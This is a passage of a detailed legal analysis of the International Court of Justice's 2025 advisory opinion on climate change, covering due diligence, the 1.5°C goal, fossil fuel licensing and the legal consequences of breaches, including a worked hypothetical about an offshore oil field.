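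The last element is notifying and consulting other states in good faith when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and these steps are necessary to prevent it. The Court considered this particularly appropriate when an activity significantly affects collective efforts, and gave the example of a change in policy on exploiting resources linked to emissions (para. 299).

Brunnée argues that omitting assessment and notification could violate the duty of prevention itself. The Court described substantive and procedural steps as the two ways a state exercises diligence, and said that states may have to answer for each separately (para. 289). Claimants would probably find it easier to challenge procedural failures, because it is much simpler to prove that a ministry never carried out an assessment than that its emissions policy was too weak.

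### Co-operation and states outside the treaties

No state can stabilise the climate alone, so the Court paired the duty of prevention with a customary duty to co-operate. It derived this duty from the UN Charter, the many environmental instruments that repeat it, and the point that uncoordinated efforts may achieve little (paras 140–141). States do not have to conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts to find appropriate forms of collective action (para. 304). They must work together on concrete emission targets, or on a method for determining what each should contribute (para. 305).

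The duty also gives lawyers a way to criticise the treaties. The Court said that the two customary duties provide a standard for judging whether existing forms of co-operation still serve their purpose and whether states need to do more, including by making new treaties (para. 307). A party therefore cannot assume that the Paris Agreement will always be enough. Matthias Petel argues on the legal blog Verfassungsblog that the Court acknowledged that states owe different amounts but did not say how to quantify the differences, either for emission cuts or for adaptation finance.

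For states that have joined the climate treaties, the customary duties may add little in practice. The Court considered that a state that complies with the treaties fully and in good faith probably meets most, but not necessarily all, of its customary obligations (para. 314). This concession to the large emitters is smaller than it seems, because states must comply with the treaties "as interpreted by the Court", and the Court interpreted them strictly.

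States outside the treaties owe the same customary duties as the parties. A non-party may, in some cases, satisfy these duties by co-operating with the parties in an equivalent way. If it does not, it has the "full burden of demonstrating" that its policies comply (para. 315). This could put it at a disadvantage, because in an ordinary lawsuit the claimant has to prove its case. The Court did not explain how the burden would work in a contentious case, and a state that rejects the Court's jurisdiction may never have to meet that burden before it.

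### The 1.5°C goal and the content of climate plans

The parties to the Paris Agreement aim to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C (para. 223). The Court held that 1.5°C has since become the primary goal (para. 224), relying on two decisions of the parties. In Glasgow in 2021 they resolved to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, and in Dubai in 2023 they repeated this and encouraged one another to set targets in line with it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a later agreement between the parties about what their treaty means is taken into account when interpreting it. The Court treated the two decisions as agreements of this kind.

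Burri doubts that the parties really agreed. Both decisions encouraged action rather than requiring it, and in their submissions to the Court, China, Russia and the United Kingdom all took a less strict view of the goal. He suspects that scientific consensus made up for incomplete legal agreement, and warns that governments may now hesitate to endorse scientific findings at conferences. His objection has some force, because the parties had already attached the phrase "pursue efforts" to 1.5°C in 2015. But they had twice singled out that figure, and the Court treated it as the benchmark against which they have to plan, not as a guarantee.

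The world is also about to miss the 1.5°C benchmark. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, notes the irony that 2024 was the first year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. One year above 1.5°C does not mean that the long-term average has passed it, but the IPCC finds that warming will more likely than not reach 1.5°C before 2040 even if emissions are very low (para. 85). The Court did not discuss how the standard would change after that, though the IPCC's finding that risks grow with every increment of warming (para. 83) suggests that the duty to cut emissions would continue.

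The goal matters legally because it limits what parties may put in their nationally determined contributions (NDCs). Several participants had argued that each party decides this for itself (para. 237). One paragraph of the Agreement leaves the content open, but the next says that each new NDC "will" go further than the last and "will" reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". The Court read "will" as prescriptive, even though the same article elsewhere uses "shall", the usual word for a legal duty (para. 240). It added that the parties' duties to explain and account for their NDCs would be meaningless if they could put whatever they liked in them (para. 244).

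A party's discretion is therefore limited. Each NDC must be more demanding than the one before (para. 241) and capable of contributing adequately to the temperature goal (para. 242). Together, the NDCs must be capable of achieving that goal (para. 249). Filing an NDC on time is not enough if its content falls short (para. 236). The standard is again stringent, so each party must do its utmost (para. 246), but what that means varies with its past emissions, level of development and national circumstances (para. 247).

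The Court distinguished obligations of result, under which a state must bring something about, from obligations of conduct, under which it must make a proper effort. Preparing and communicating an NDC is an obligation of result (para. 235), whereas achieving the cuts it promises is an obligation of conduct (paras 251–253). A government that promises to cut emissions by 40 per cent and enforces strong laws has probably complied even if it achieves only 35 per cent. If it passes no laws, it has probably not complied, even if a recession cuts emissions by the full 40 per cent.

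This strict reading of the Agreement also protected the Court's earlier finding that treaty and custom are compatible. If the Agreement had given parties complete freedom over their plans, a stringent customary duty to cut emissions would have conflicted with it, which was the inconsistency the large emitters needed. The reasoning is somewhat circular, because the Court used custom to interpret the treaties (para. 242) and the treaties to give content to custom (para. 313). The Vienna Convention allows the first, since it requires interpreters to consider other relevant rules that apply between the parties (para. 311). But negotiators may feel cheated, because they often settle on a weaker verb when a stronger one would prevent agreement. Brunnée acknowledges that Daniel Bodansky and Susan Biniaz have raised important concerns about the Opinion's effect on such techniques.

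### Whether the standard can decide a case

The most practical objection is that judges may be unable to decide cases using a standard with so many variables. Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ’s application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, finds both the content of the duty of prevention and how courts could assess compliance unclear. The Court conceded that applying the elements "may be a complex operation", but said the assessment should be objective (para. 300).

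Brunnée is much more confident and calls the requirements "adaptable, stringent and remarkably concrete". She is right about some of them, because a judge can check whether a government assessed a major project, whether it enforces its emissions law and whether its new climate plan is weaker than its old one. Foster compares the Court's requirements for NDCs to the administrative law tests that judges use to review government decisions, and expects litigants to rely on them in national courts.

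The standard seems less able to settle a dispute about numbers. If all the parties' plans together would deliver 60 per cent of the cuts needed for 1.5°C, at least one plan must be inadequate, but the collective test does not identify which. A rich country that plans to halve its emissions can say that it is doing its utmost, and its critics can say that a country with its history should cut them by 70 per cent. The Court listed the factors that bear on the answer without saying how to weigh them. This gap matters because in 2023 the parties themselves concluded that they were not collectively on track (para. 243).

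Mayer proposes reading the Opinion as allowing courts to use a set of indicia, or signs, to decide whether a state's efforts as a whole are consistent with customary law. This seems the most workable approach because a court could find against a state that does badly on most of the signs without first calculating that state's exact share of the world's remaining emissions. Close cases would still depend a good deal on the judge.

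Fisher and Gordhan (2026) argue in *'Hope With Teeth'* that the critics expect too much of an advisory opinion. They cite Judge Bhandari's remark that the advisory function is not meant to define every climate obligation in full and concrete terms. They make the same reply to Judge Yusuf, who accused his colleagues of "extreme formalism" for discussing states in general when the evidence showed who had caused most of the harm. The General Assembly had asked two broad questions, and the Court was not deciding a dispute. This is a fair defence of the judges, and their silence about individual states probably made it easier for them to agree. But the next court to hear a case against a particular government will have no agreed method for calculating what that government owes.

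Lima expects decisions by the treaty parties, domestic measures and case law to supply the missing detail, and thinks they may also raise the standard. Because the diligence required changes with science, technology and a state's wealth, a policy that satisfies the duty today could, if left unchanged, breach it in ten years.

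## What the Court said about producing, licensing and subsidising fossil fuels

Most of what the Court said about extracting fossil fuels is in four of the Opinion's 457 paragraphs, and only two of those mention fossil fuels by name. Lawyers disagree about what they mean. The strong reading is that governments may no longer license new coal, oil or gas projects. The narrow reading is that they may, if they assess the climate effects, can justify the decision and regulate the company. The wording is closer to the narrow reading, although even that requires more than paperwork from governments.

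### How production came within the question

The General Assembly had asked about emissions, and the Court first decided that the request covered states that extract fuel for others to burn. According to the United Nations text, the inquiry extends to all state conduct through which emissions harm the climate, including "both consumption and production activities" (para. 94). The Court relied on the broad term "climate system" in the request (para. 95) and found that the General Assembly had set no territorial limits (para. 96). The absence of territorial limits matters to exporters because most of the damage from their fuel occurs after it leaves the country. The inquiry also covers private companies under a state's jurisdiction or effective control (para. 95).

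The Court found confirmation that the General Assembly's question covered fossil fuel production in the replies to Judge Cleveland's question about producers. Most of the participants that replied said that climate obligations do not fall only on consumers and end users, but also cover "ongoing production, licensing and subsidizing of fossil fuels" (para. 94). The Court was summarising their views to interpret the General Assembly's question, and had not yet reached what producers owe. Jochen von Bernstorff and Ingo Venzke, however, quote the phrase as a statement by the Court about what states owe, in Verfassungsblog's *The Struggle Against Fossil Sovereignty* (2025). The University of Sussex's *What does the International Court of Justice ruling mean for fossil fuel* uses it in much the same way.

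The replies are also fairly weak evidence of what the General Assembly meant, because states wrote them 21 months after it adopted a resolution that avoided the words "fossil fuel". The wording of the questions is better evidence. The Court said it did not need to reformulate them (para. 90), but Judge Yusuf thought it had done more than interpret them. Papadaki (2026) takes up his criticism in discussing the vulnerable states in question (b), not producers.

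### The sentence about licences

The sentence that worries fossil fuel producers is in the part of the Opinion on attribution. Some states had argued that climate harm has too many contributors for the law to hold any one of them responsible (para. 426). The Court replied that the conduct of a state's organs is attributable to the state. It added that a state's failure to "take appropriate action" to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, "including through" fossil fuel production, fossil fuel consumption, the granting of exploration licences or the provision of subsidies, "may constitute an internationally wrongful act" (para. 427).

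The subject of the sentence is the failure, and the four activities are ways in which a state can fail. If the activities were wrongful in themselves, every state would be breaking the law, because every state burns fossil fuels. Nobody reads the sentence as making consumption itself unlawful, and the Court listed production alongside it without distinguishing the two. The Court added that the wrongful act is "not the emission of GHGs per se" but the breach of a state's obligations to protect the climate. By the same reasoning, granting a licence is unlawful only if it breaches one of those obligations.

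Summaries of the Opinion often omit that the potential wrongful act is a State's failure to take appropriate action to protect the climate. In a statement on ReliefWeb, UN experts applauded the Court for stating that production, consumption, licences and subsidies may constitute a wrongful act. Because of the word "may", that isn't quite false, but it emphasises the activities, whereas a court would have to examine the government's effort.

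The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin errs in the other direction. It ties the example of subsidies to a state's failure to limit emissions from private actors. The Court discussed that failure in paragraph 428, where it answered the argument that states are not responsible for what companies do and gave poor regulation as one example of a breach. The subsidies example is in paragraph 427, which is not limited to private actors' emissions and also applies to a government that pays for drilling out of its own budget.

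The Court's list includes exploration licences, which governments grant before anyone knows how much oil is there, so a ministry cannot assume that its climate obligations begin only when a company applies to start pumping. Foster reads the list as implicitly including exports. That reading is reasonable given the breadth of paragraph 94, but the Court did not mention exports.

The Court also drew no line between new and existing fields. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *International Court of Justice declares states have obligation to address fossil fuels* (2025), a statement by campaigners for a treaty to phase out fossil fuels, accordingly sees implications for "ongoing and future" production. This is awkward for the strong reading, because if paragraph 427 prohibited new licences merely by listing them, it would also prohibit pumping from every field now in operation. The idea that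 the law should draw the line at new projects comes from climate science and energy modelling, not from the opinion.

The Court explained subsidies the least. It did not define them or limit them to "inefficient" ones, the word governments had used at climate conferences when calling for a phase-out. Its wording could cover both a tax break for an offshore driller and subsidised cooking gas for poor households. The general standard of diligence would apply differently to the two, because it depends on a state's means and circumstances (para. 292). A rich government would find the tax break hard to defend, because it must use all the means at its disposal to prevent harm and would be spending public money to encourage the activity that causes it. However, the Court did not order any state to abolish its subsidies.

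### Assessing the emissions from burning the fuel

Whether a ministry must count the carbon dioxide from burning exported oil depends mainly on one awkwardly worded sentence. The Court allowed states to assess many activities together, but said that such general procedures "do not exclude" that specific climate effects "must be assessed" for an individual project, for example to examine its "possible downstream effects" (para. 298). It then added that it is "important" for all states to assess particularly significant projects.

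A government that wanted to leave downstream emissions out of an assessment could argue that the opinion allows it. The Court wrote "important" rather than "obligatory", set no threshold for a particularly significant project and left the specific content of an assessment to national law. Von Bernstorff and Venzke, who want the law to restrict fossil fuels, say only that the required assessments can include downstream effects and that the Court suggested they probably should.

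The duty looks firmer for a large oil field. When a state decides what an assessment should contain, it must consider the project's likely effects and exercise due diligence (para. 298). The Court also named failure to carry out environmental impact assessments as an example of a wrongful act (para. 444). According to the University of Sussex, about 75 per cent of the emissions from a barrel of oil come from its final use, so an assessment that covered only extraction would miss most of the harm. The ministry could not call that harm speculative either, since the UK Supreme Court has described it as a "virtual certainty" that extracted fuel will contribute to warming.

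Paragraph 299, on notifying and consulting other states about matters such as changes in resource policy, could also affect producers. Ending a ban on offshore drilling would be such a change. Granting another licence under an existing policy might not be, although licensing a very large field could still significantly affect collective efforts. The Court did not give consulted states a veto, and it did not say which states a government should notify when the whole world is at risk or how long it should wait for replies.

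### What the Opinion does not contain

Nowhere did the Court tell states to stop issuing licences, and it named no producer (paras 106 and 108).

The Court also did not mention fossil fuels in the operative clause, the formal conclusions on which the judges voted (para. 457). Carbon Brief's *ICJ* reported that the 15 judges had unanimously concluded that the production and consumption of fossil fuels may be wrongful. But the unanimous vote was on the operative clause, and the sentence about production is in the reasoning, where no judge had to vote on it separately. The reasoning is still the Court's own, and other courts can rely on it.

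The omission does not exempt producers. The operative clause requires states to use all the means at their disposal to prevent activities within their jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to the climate system, and operating an oil field is such an activity. But a lawyer who wants to apply the clause to oil has to go back to paragraphs 94 and 427, where the language is qualified.

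### The judges who wanted to go further

Eleven of the fifteen judges added their own texts to the Opinion, alone or jointly (International Court of Justice, 2025). The joint declaration by Judges Bhandari and Cleveland is the most important of these for fossil fuel producers.

They argued that harm will be inevitable and irreversible if production, licensing and subsidies continue at their present pace, and that the Court should have said so more forcefully. Foster's *Implications for continued fossil fuel exploration, exploitation, export and consumption* quotes their warning that "global production of fossil fuels is on a collision course with the scientific consensus" (declaration, para. 7). They noted in paragraph 8 that emissions from existing fossil fuel infrastructure would already take the world past 1.5°C of warming, yet States planned to produce more than twice as much fossil fuel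 in 2030 as that limit allows. Citing a 2021 report by the International Energy Agency, they concluded that staying below 1.5°C leaves no room for new extraction projects.

IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States' Climate Obligations* summarises the declaration as saying that a state's nationally determined contribution (NDC) has to address fossil fuel production, licensing and subsidies, and that states need rules for phasing out fossil fuels. Including production in NDCs would close the accounting gap that lets an exporter write a climate plan without mentioning its exports. The Court itself did not say that an NDC must cover production.

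On impact assessment, the two judges presented their view as the Court's. They wrote that the Court "acknowledges" that assessments "must take into account" the cumulative effect of all relevant activities, including the foreseeable downstream consequences in other jurisdictions (declaration, para. 13, quoted by von Bernstorff and Venzke). The Court's own sentence also uses "must", but with qualifications, and it does not mention other jurisdictions. The two judges' reading is plausible, and both took part in the deliberations, but it is more definite than the text the other thirteen judges agreed to.

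A declaration gives the opinion of the judges who sign it. National judges may well find this one persuasive, and lawyers will probably quote it often because it is short and specific. But if Bhandari and Cleveland thought the Court had been too restrained, a government can reply that the Court considered stronger language and did not adopt it. The deliberations are secret, so nobody outside the Court can tell whether the majority rejected the two judges' position or wanted to leave it for a later case.

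In a declaration of her own, Cleveland noted that investment treaties can make it expensive to stop drilling. The British company Rockhopper had bought an Italian business hoping to obtain offshore drilling rights, and sued Italy after parliament banned oil exploration close to the coast. In 2022 arbitrators awarded it US$250 million, more than six times what it had paid for the business, although an annulment committee has since set the award aside for reasons unrelated to the merits. Cleveland wrote that tribunals should interpret investment treaties in the light of states' climate obligations, including the stringent standard of diligence (para. 22 of her declaration). Her approach would give a government a better defence when it refuses or cancels a project, but it does not decide whether the government had to refuse the project.

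Judge Yusuf would have considered liability even where a state has broken no rule. Some treaties already impose such liability. A state that launches a satellite, for example, can owe compensation for damage on the ground even if it did nothing unlawful. The Court read question (b) as asking only about breaches (para. 105), so it did not decide whether a producer that had exercised full diligence might still have to pay for the harm its fuel causes.

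### Whether new licences are unlawful

Elizabeth Donger makes the fullest case for the strong reading in Verfassungsblog's *The State Duty Not to Approve New Fossil Fuels* (2026). She begins with the Court's finding that 1.5°C is the primary temperature goal, then compares the carbon dioxide the world can still emit with the fuel in projects that companies have already developed or are building. Burning all of that fuel would take warming past 2°C. Researchers estimate that about 60 per cent of it has to stay in the ground to keep warming below 1.5°C.

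Suppose existing projects contain 100 units of fuel, of which the world can burn 40 and must leave 60. If a government then licenses a new field with 10 units, the world can still burn only 40, so it must now leave 70 of the 110. The new licence is compatible with the goal only if producers elsewhere leave another 10 units in the ground. Donger considers early closures too speculative to rely on, because companies, unions and governments all have strong reasons to keep a working field open. Under the precautionary principle, she argues, states must assume that newly developed reserves will be burned. She adds that the world can meet its energy needs without new projects, so a state that approves them can hardly claim to be making its best effort.

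The Opinion supports part of this argument. The Court treated 1.5°C as the benchmark, required stringent diligence and rejected the excuse that one state's contribution is too small to matter. The argument is weaker where Donger relies on the treaty duty of developed countries to conserve "reservoirs" of greenhouse gases and says that these include fossil fuel deposits. The Court's examples of reservoirs and sinks were forests and the ocean (para. 72), and it described a duty to preserve their "absorption capacity" (para. 446), which an undrilled oil field does not have.

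The factual premise is also disputed. Peter Erickson commented under the article that several 1.5°C scenarios do include new oil and gas fields, and that new fields are not incompatible with the goal just because they are not needed. Verfassungsblog corrected a sentence that had said none of the scenarios in one group allowed for new projects, and it now says this of the "vast majority". Donger replied that her legal argument depends on the carbon budget and precaution, and that she used the scenarios only to answer the defence that new fields are essential. That is a fair answer, but it means her argument relies heavily on precaution. A government could try to rebut her assumption for its own territory by passing a law that closes an old field before the new one opens.

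Some governments have endorsed something close to her premise. The *Belem Declaration on the Transition Away from Fossil Fuels* (2025), which its signatories issued at the COP30 climate conference, describes emissions from continued production, licensing and subsidies as incompatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. A state that signed it and then opened a new oil province would need to justify that decision. But the declaration reflects only its signatories' views, and the Court's test, whether a state had failed to take appropriate action, has to be applied to each state separately.

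The main legal difficulty with a ban is that a global excess of fuel does not show which states must leave their share in the ground. "No new fields anywhere" avoids the problem by applying the same rule to every state, Norway and Guyana alike. That is a large part of its appeal, but the Court made the standard depend on each state's situation (para. 292). Filip Křepelka, a Czech legal scholar who also commented on the article, asked about Ukraine, which has lost control of major coal mines and needs energy to fight a war. Donger argues that limited capacity cannot justify conduct that is fundamentally incompatible with due diligence. That is right in principle, but it assumes that every new project is incompatible, which is the point in dispute.

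The narrow reading fits paragraph 427 better because it leaves the result to the facts of each case. But a government would be wrong to take it to mean that complete paperwork is enough, because states have to take substantive measures as well as procedural steps (para. 295). A ministry could publish an excellent assessment and still commit a breach by ignoring its findings. Von Bernstorff and Venzke come close to this position. They say that new licences are wrongful "under certain conditions". The main condition is that the project conflicts with the state's own duty to reduce emissions in line with 1.5°C.

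Two proposals fall between these readings. A University of Amsterdam briefing finds "a strong presumption against" new exploration and production. Van Asselt and Rao accept that fossil fuel activities are not illegal in themselves, but see the burden shifting to producing states to justify them. The Court expressly placed a burden of proof only on states outside the climate treaties (para. 315), so it laid down neither proposal as a rule. But both seem sound as predictions of how courts would treat rich producers. Once a claimant has shown that a wealthy government knew about the carbon budget and licensed more oil anyway, a judge applying a stringent standard will want the government to explain its decision.

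### A field with 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide

Suppose a rich coastal state in the Paris Agreement is deciding whether to license an offshore oil field. The field would operate for 20 years, and the state would export all the oil. Burning it would release 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If burning accounts for 75 per cent of the oil's total emissions, the University of Sussex's figure for a typical barrel, then extracting, transporting and refining it would add about 67 million tonnes, for a total of about 267 million.

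| Stage | What the state has to do | What the Court left open |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | Obtain the best available science and assess the project, in all likelihood including the 200 million tonnes (paras 283 and 298) | The method, and how large a project must be to need its own assessment |
| Other states | Notify and consult in good faith if the licence changes policy or significantly affects collective efforts (para. 299) | Whom to notify, and for how long to consult |
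| The decision | Use all the means at its disposal to prevent significant harm (para. 292) | Whether that means refusing the licence |
| After a licence | Regulate the company, enforce the rules and use available technology to cut emissions (paras 281, 286 and 428) | How strict the conditions must be |

The state's emissions inventory would leave out most of these emissions. It would record at most the 67 million tonnes, or a little over 3 million a year, and less if the refineries are abroad. The other 10 million tonnes a year would appear in the inventories of the countries that burn the oil. The state could offset its 3 million with a few more wind farms, meet the target in its NDC and argue that it had done its duty. Full compliance with the climate treaties would help its case but might not be enough (para. 314), because the customary duty covers activities on the state's territory wherever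 the resulting emissions occur.

The ministry might also argue that other producers would replace much of the oil if it refused. If they replaced 60 per cent, the field would increase total combustion emissions by only 80 million tonnes, not 200 million. Unlike the "drop in the ocean" defence, which is about how small the harm is, this argument is about how much extra harm the licence causes. The Court did not address it. According to Donger, a Norwegian appeals court has since treated such substitution as irrelevant.

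The outcome would depend on what else the state had done. If the ministry assessed only the 67 million tonnes, or nothing at all, a claimant could argue strongly that the state had failed to exercise diligence, without having to prove that the field should never open. Even if the ministry counted everything, the licence could be part of a substantive breach if the state was also expanding production, subsidising the drillers and submitting an NDC no stronger than its last one. The state might then have to revoke the licence under the duty of cessation (para. 447).

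The hardest case is a government that assesses the full 267 million tonnes, consults its neighbours, cuts domestic emissions steeply and closes an older field with the same amount of oil. Donger would probably still oppose the new project, because every new project adds to reserves that are already too large. The government would answer that its own reserves have not grown. The Court gave judges no rule for choosing between these arguments. It also did not say how much weight to give a closure, or whether a promise to close the old field in ten years would count.

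## From a breach to legal consequences

Suppose the coastal state licensed its offshore field after counting only the emissions from extraction, and a judge would call that a failure of due diligence. An island state with flooding coasts wants the licence revoked and compensation for its losses. The Opinion provides good arguments for revoking the licence but much weaker ones for compensation. The island state can get a binding order for either only if some court has jurisdiction over the producer.

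The producer would probably argue first that the climate treaties have their own arrangements for such complaints. Article 8 of the Paris Agreement deals with "loss and damage" from climate change, and Article 15 sets up a compliance committee. The Court found that neither replaces the ordinary rules on state responsibility (para. 418). Article 8 encourages co-operation, and the decision by which governments adopted the Agreement says that the article provides no basis for liability or compensation (paras 414–415). The committee cannot settle disputes or order remedies (para. 416). The sentence about liability blocks only claims based on Article 8, although rich countries may have regarded it as general protection. The island would base its claim on the customary duty to prevent harm.

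### The state's own failure

Although a private company will drill the wells and foreign motorists will burn the oil, the claim against the producing state concerns its own failure to regulate the company (para. 428). The Court supported this reasoning with several precedents, including its 1980 judgment on the United States embassy in Tehran. Militants had seized the embassy, and the Court held Iran responsible for failing to protect it, even for the period when the militants were not acting for the state.

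This makes the evidence much easier to collect. The island can rely on the licence, the assessment, the emissions rules and the inspection record, without having to show that the ministry directed the drilling. The same approach helps in cases involving state-owned oil companies. The duty to regulate covers public operators too (para. 282), so the claimant can skip a difficult argument about whether the company acted as an arm of the government. But the state does not guarantee the company's behaviour, and it would have a good defence if the operator secretly broke its licence conditions even though the ministry inspected properly.

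In climate science, unlike in law, "attribution" means estimating how much each cause contributed to an effect (para. 425). Every claim against a producer needs attribution in the legal sense, and a claim for compensation also needs the scientific kind.

### One producer among many

The producer will also argue that many others contributed, but this does not prevent a claim (para. 430). Each injured state may separately invoke the responsibility of every state whose wrongful act damaged the climate system (para. 431). The island can therefore proceed against one producer without pursuing the others.

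The Court added that science can determine each state's total contribution to global emissions, past and present (para. 429). This is less helpful for an exporter, because the Court's first example of the data was the emissions information that states report under the UN Framework Convention, which would put most of the field's 200 million tonnes in other countries' totals. The Court did not say whether a judge should assign those tonnes to the producer, the consumer or both. If the importing country also failed to restrain its emissions, the same tonnes could count in claims against both countries.

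The *Monetary Gold* principle, named after a 1954 case about gold looted from Rome, poses a further difficulty. The Court will not decide a dispute if it would first have to rule on the legal position of a state that is not a party to the case. Foster expects that this objection could arise in climate cases, despite what the Court said about suing one state alone, and thinks its force would depend on the issues in dispute. A claim about the licence seems fairly safe, because the judge needs to examine only one government's conduct. The objection is stronger against a claim for a share of worldwide damage if the judge cannot calculate that share without deciding which other states also broke the law.

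### When the claimant must prove damage

A state can commit a breach without causing harm, so damage and its causal link to the breach matter only for reparation (para. 433). If the ministry never assessed the emissions from burning the oil, the state has already committed the breach before drilling starts.

For reparation, some participants had argued that nobody could ever prove causation in climate cases, and others that courts should presume it. The Court rejected both positions (paras 434–435). It kept its usual test, a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, and considered it flexible enough for climate change (para. 436). The claimant has to establish two links (para. 437):

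1. Human-caused climate change contributed to the event or trend, such as a flood or a rise in sea level.
2. The damage can be attributed, to some extent, to the particular state or group of states.

Scientific evidence can often establish the first link. The Court relied on IPCC data connecting human influence to observed increases in heatwaves, flooding and drought. Foster notes that this evidence is general and concerns only the increases. An island seeking to establish the link for a particular flood would still need a study of that flood.

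The link to the producer is harder to prove, partly because the damage must result from the breach and not just from the oil. If the ministry would have granted the licence even after a full assessment, the missing assessment made no difference to the flood, because the same oil would have burned anyway. A procedural failure is therefore a poor basis for compensation, although it is probably the easiest breach to prove. The island would have a stronger claim if it could show that a diligent government would have refused the licence or permitted a smaller field.

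In *State Responsibility and the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Niklas Reetz regrets that the Court discussed causation only in terms of harm to states and individuals. If harm to the climate system itself were enough, a claimant would have to show only that the respondent contributed to climate change, without linking that contribution to a particular flood. Reetz thinks the Opinion leaves room for this argument. Accepting it would make causation easier to prove, although someone would still have to put a price on damage to the atmosphere.

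### Which states may claim

The island is an injured state if it can show damage of its own. But the Court also held that the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system is an erga omnes obligation, one that each state owes to all the others, because all states have a common interest in protecting the atmosphere (para. 440). Any state may therefore object to a breach (para. 442), so a landlocked country with no flood damage could challenge the licence.

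An uninjured state cannot claim reparation for itself, but it may ask for an end to the breach, for guarantees against repetition, and for reparation in the interest of the injured state or other beneficiaries (para. 443). Jackson and Paddeu (2026), in *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations*, point out that the Court had never before accepted a request for reparation on behalf of others. When the International Law Commission proposed the rule allowing such requests in 2001, it admitted that the rule involved "a measure of progressive development", meaning that it went somewhat beyond existing law. The Court adopted the rule without citing any state practice since then.

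Cases unrelated to climate may soon test claims made on behalf of others. The Gambia has asked for reparation for the victims in its genocide case against Myanmar. South Africa has done the same in its case against Israel, as have Canada and the Netherlands in their case against Syria under the Convention against Torture. Jackson and Paddeu say it remains unclear whether an injured state could later sue for the same loss, and how the money would reach the people it is meant for. They mention the UN's Loss and Damage Fund as one possible channel.

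They also find the Court unclear about which treaty obligations are owed to every party. Paragraph 440 includes all obligations under the UN Framework Convention and the Paris Agreement, while paragraph 441 refers only to the "main mitigation obligations". The difference would be a concern for a state complaining about weak climate finance, but a claim about an oil licence could rely on the customary duty, which the Court named expressly.

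Judge Yusuf thought the Court should have done more for the states that had asked for the Opinion. He criticised it for not examining whether small island states count as injured states as a group. Without a finding that they do, each of them has to prove its own injury before it can claim compensation for itself.

### Making the producer stop

A state that breaches a duty is still bound by it (para. 446), even if it pays compensation for the breach. The ministry in the example would still have to assess the emissions it left out. If the breach is an inadequate NDC, the Court said, a competent court could order the state to adopt one that meets its obligations. A state that misses the deadline for a new NDC must still submit one, which matters because, by Foster's count, around 170 parties missed the February 2025 deadline.

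Cessation applies if the breach is continuing. It may require a state to revoke the administrative, legislative and other measures that constitute the wrongful act (para. 447), and to use all means at its disposal to reduce emissions to the extent its obligations require (para. 448). According to Foster, this could include cancelling oil and gas licences. The producer could reply that granting the licence was a single past act, so no breach is continuing. The island would answer that the failure to prevent harm lasts as long as the field operates. The Court left the duration of such breaches to future cases (para. 423), but the island's answer is better where the state still has the power to stop the drilling.

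Revocation is not automatic, though. In the 2010 pulp mills case, the Court found that Uruguay had failed to inform and consult Argentina properly before authorising the mills. It held that declaring this breach was a sufficient remedy, and refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill already running. It found that Uruguay had not breached its substantive duties to protect the river. An oil producer that skipped an assessment would cite this judgment and offer to carry one out. The island's case for revocation would be much stronger if it could show that the licence itself was incompatible with due diligence, and stronger still if it sued before production began.

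A court may also require assurances and guarantees of non-repetition "in appropriate circumstances" (para. 448). For this producer, a suitable guarantee might be a law barring the ministry from granting any licence until it has assessed the emissions from burning the fuel.

### Making good the damage

Reparation should, as far as possible, restore the situation that would have existed without the breach (para. 450). Restitution, one of the three forms the Court described, means putting things back as they were. This is often impossible for environmental harm, but could include rebuilding infrastructure or restoring ecosystems (para. 451). Judge Aurescu would have included, as restitution, continued recognition of the maritime zones and statehood of countries that are losing land to the sea. Such recognition costs the responsible state much less than rebuilding a port and may be worth more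 to an island state.

Compensation covers losses that restitution cannot repair, provided that they can be valued in money (para. 452). It can cover damage to nature itself as well as a state's expenses (para. 453). Satisfaction addresses less material injury, for example through an apology or a court's declaration that the state acted unlawfully (para. 455).

When the evidence shows damage but not its exact extent, a court may in exceptional cases award a "global sum", a single amount within the range the evidence supports, taking fairness into account (para. 454). The Court did this in 2022 for the Democratic Republic of the Congo's claim against Uganda over an armed conflict. According to Foster, the Congo had sought some US$13 billion and received US$325 million, about 2.5 per cent. She suggests that a cautious reader of the Opinion should expect a declaration, a global sum, or both.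 That seems right, though a small island state might still find either worth having.

### Why compensation is harder to win than cessation

The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. The offshore field would release 200 million tonnes when customers burn its oil, which is 0.2 billion. Its contribution to warming is therefore:

0.45°C × 0.2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00009°C

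No thermometer on the island could detect the warming caused by the field. Suppose total warming has reached 1.5°C by the time the last of the oil burns, so that the field accounts for 0.006 per cent of it. A cyclone then does US$1 billion of damage to the island, and scientists attribute a quarter of the loss, US$250 million, to climate change. If a court divided the US$250 million strictly in proportion to warming, the field's share would be US$15,000. If other producers would have replaced 60 per cent of the oil, the share would fall to US$6,000, which is less than the expert report would cost.

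The calculation is crude because damage does not rise linearly with temperature, and the field's carbon dioxide will affect many countries for a very long time. The island could also claim for all its climate losses, not just one storm, and challenge the producer's whole policy. If unlawful conduct by that state had led to 10 billion tonnes of emissions, the same method would give 0.0045°C of warming and US$750,000 of the cyclone damage. But the island would then have to show that the breaches caused all 10 billion tonnes, and Foster notes that not all of a state's emissions will be unlawful.

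Cessation does not depend on any of these numbers. To rule on whether the producing state must revoke the licence, a judge must decide whether the state is in breach and whether the breach continues. The state cannot escape its duty of prevention by showing that the field adds only 0.00009°C, which is the "drop in the ocean" defence again (para. 277). The most valuable order for the island may therefore be one that keeps the oil in the ground, even though it would not pay for a sea wall.

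Judge Nolte warned against "false hopes" that lawsuits could supplement the finance available under the climate treaties. Reetz replies that the consequences of a breach go well beyond compensation. Nolte is probably right about the money, but Reetz is also right, because having to cancel a licence is a serious consequence for a government even if it owes no damages.

### Dividing the bill

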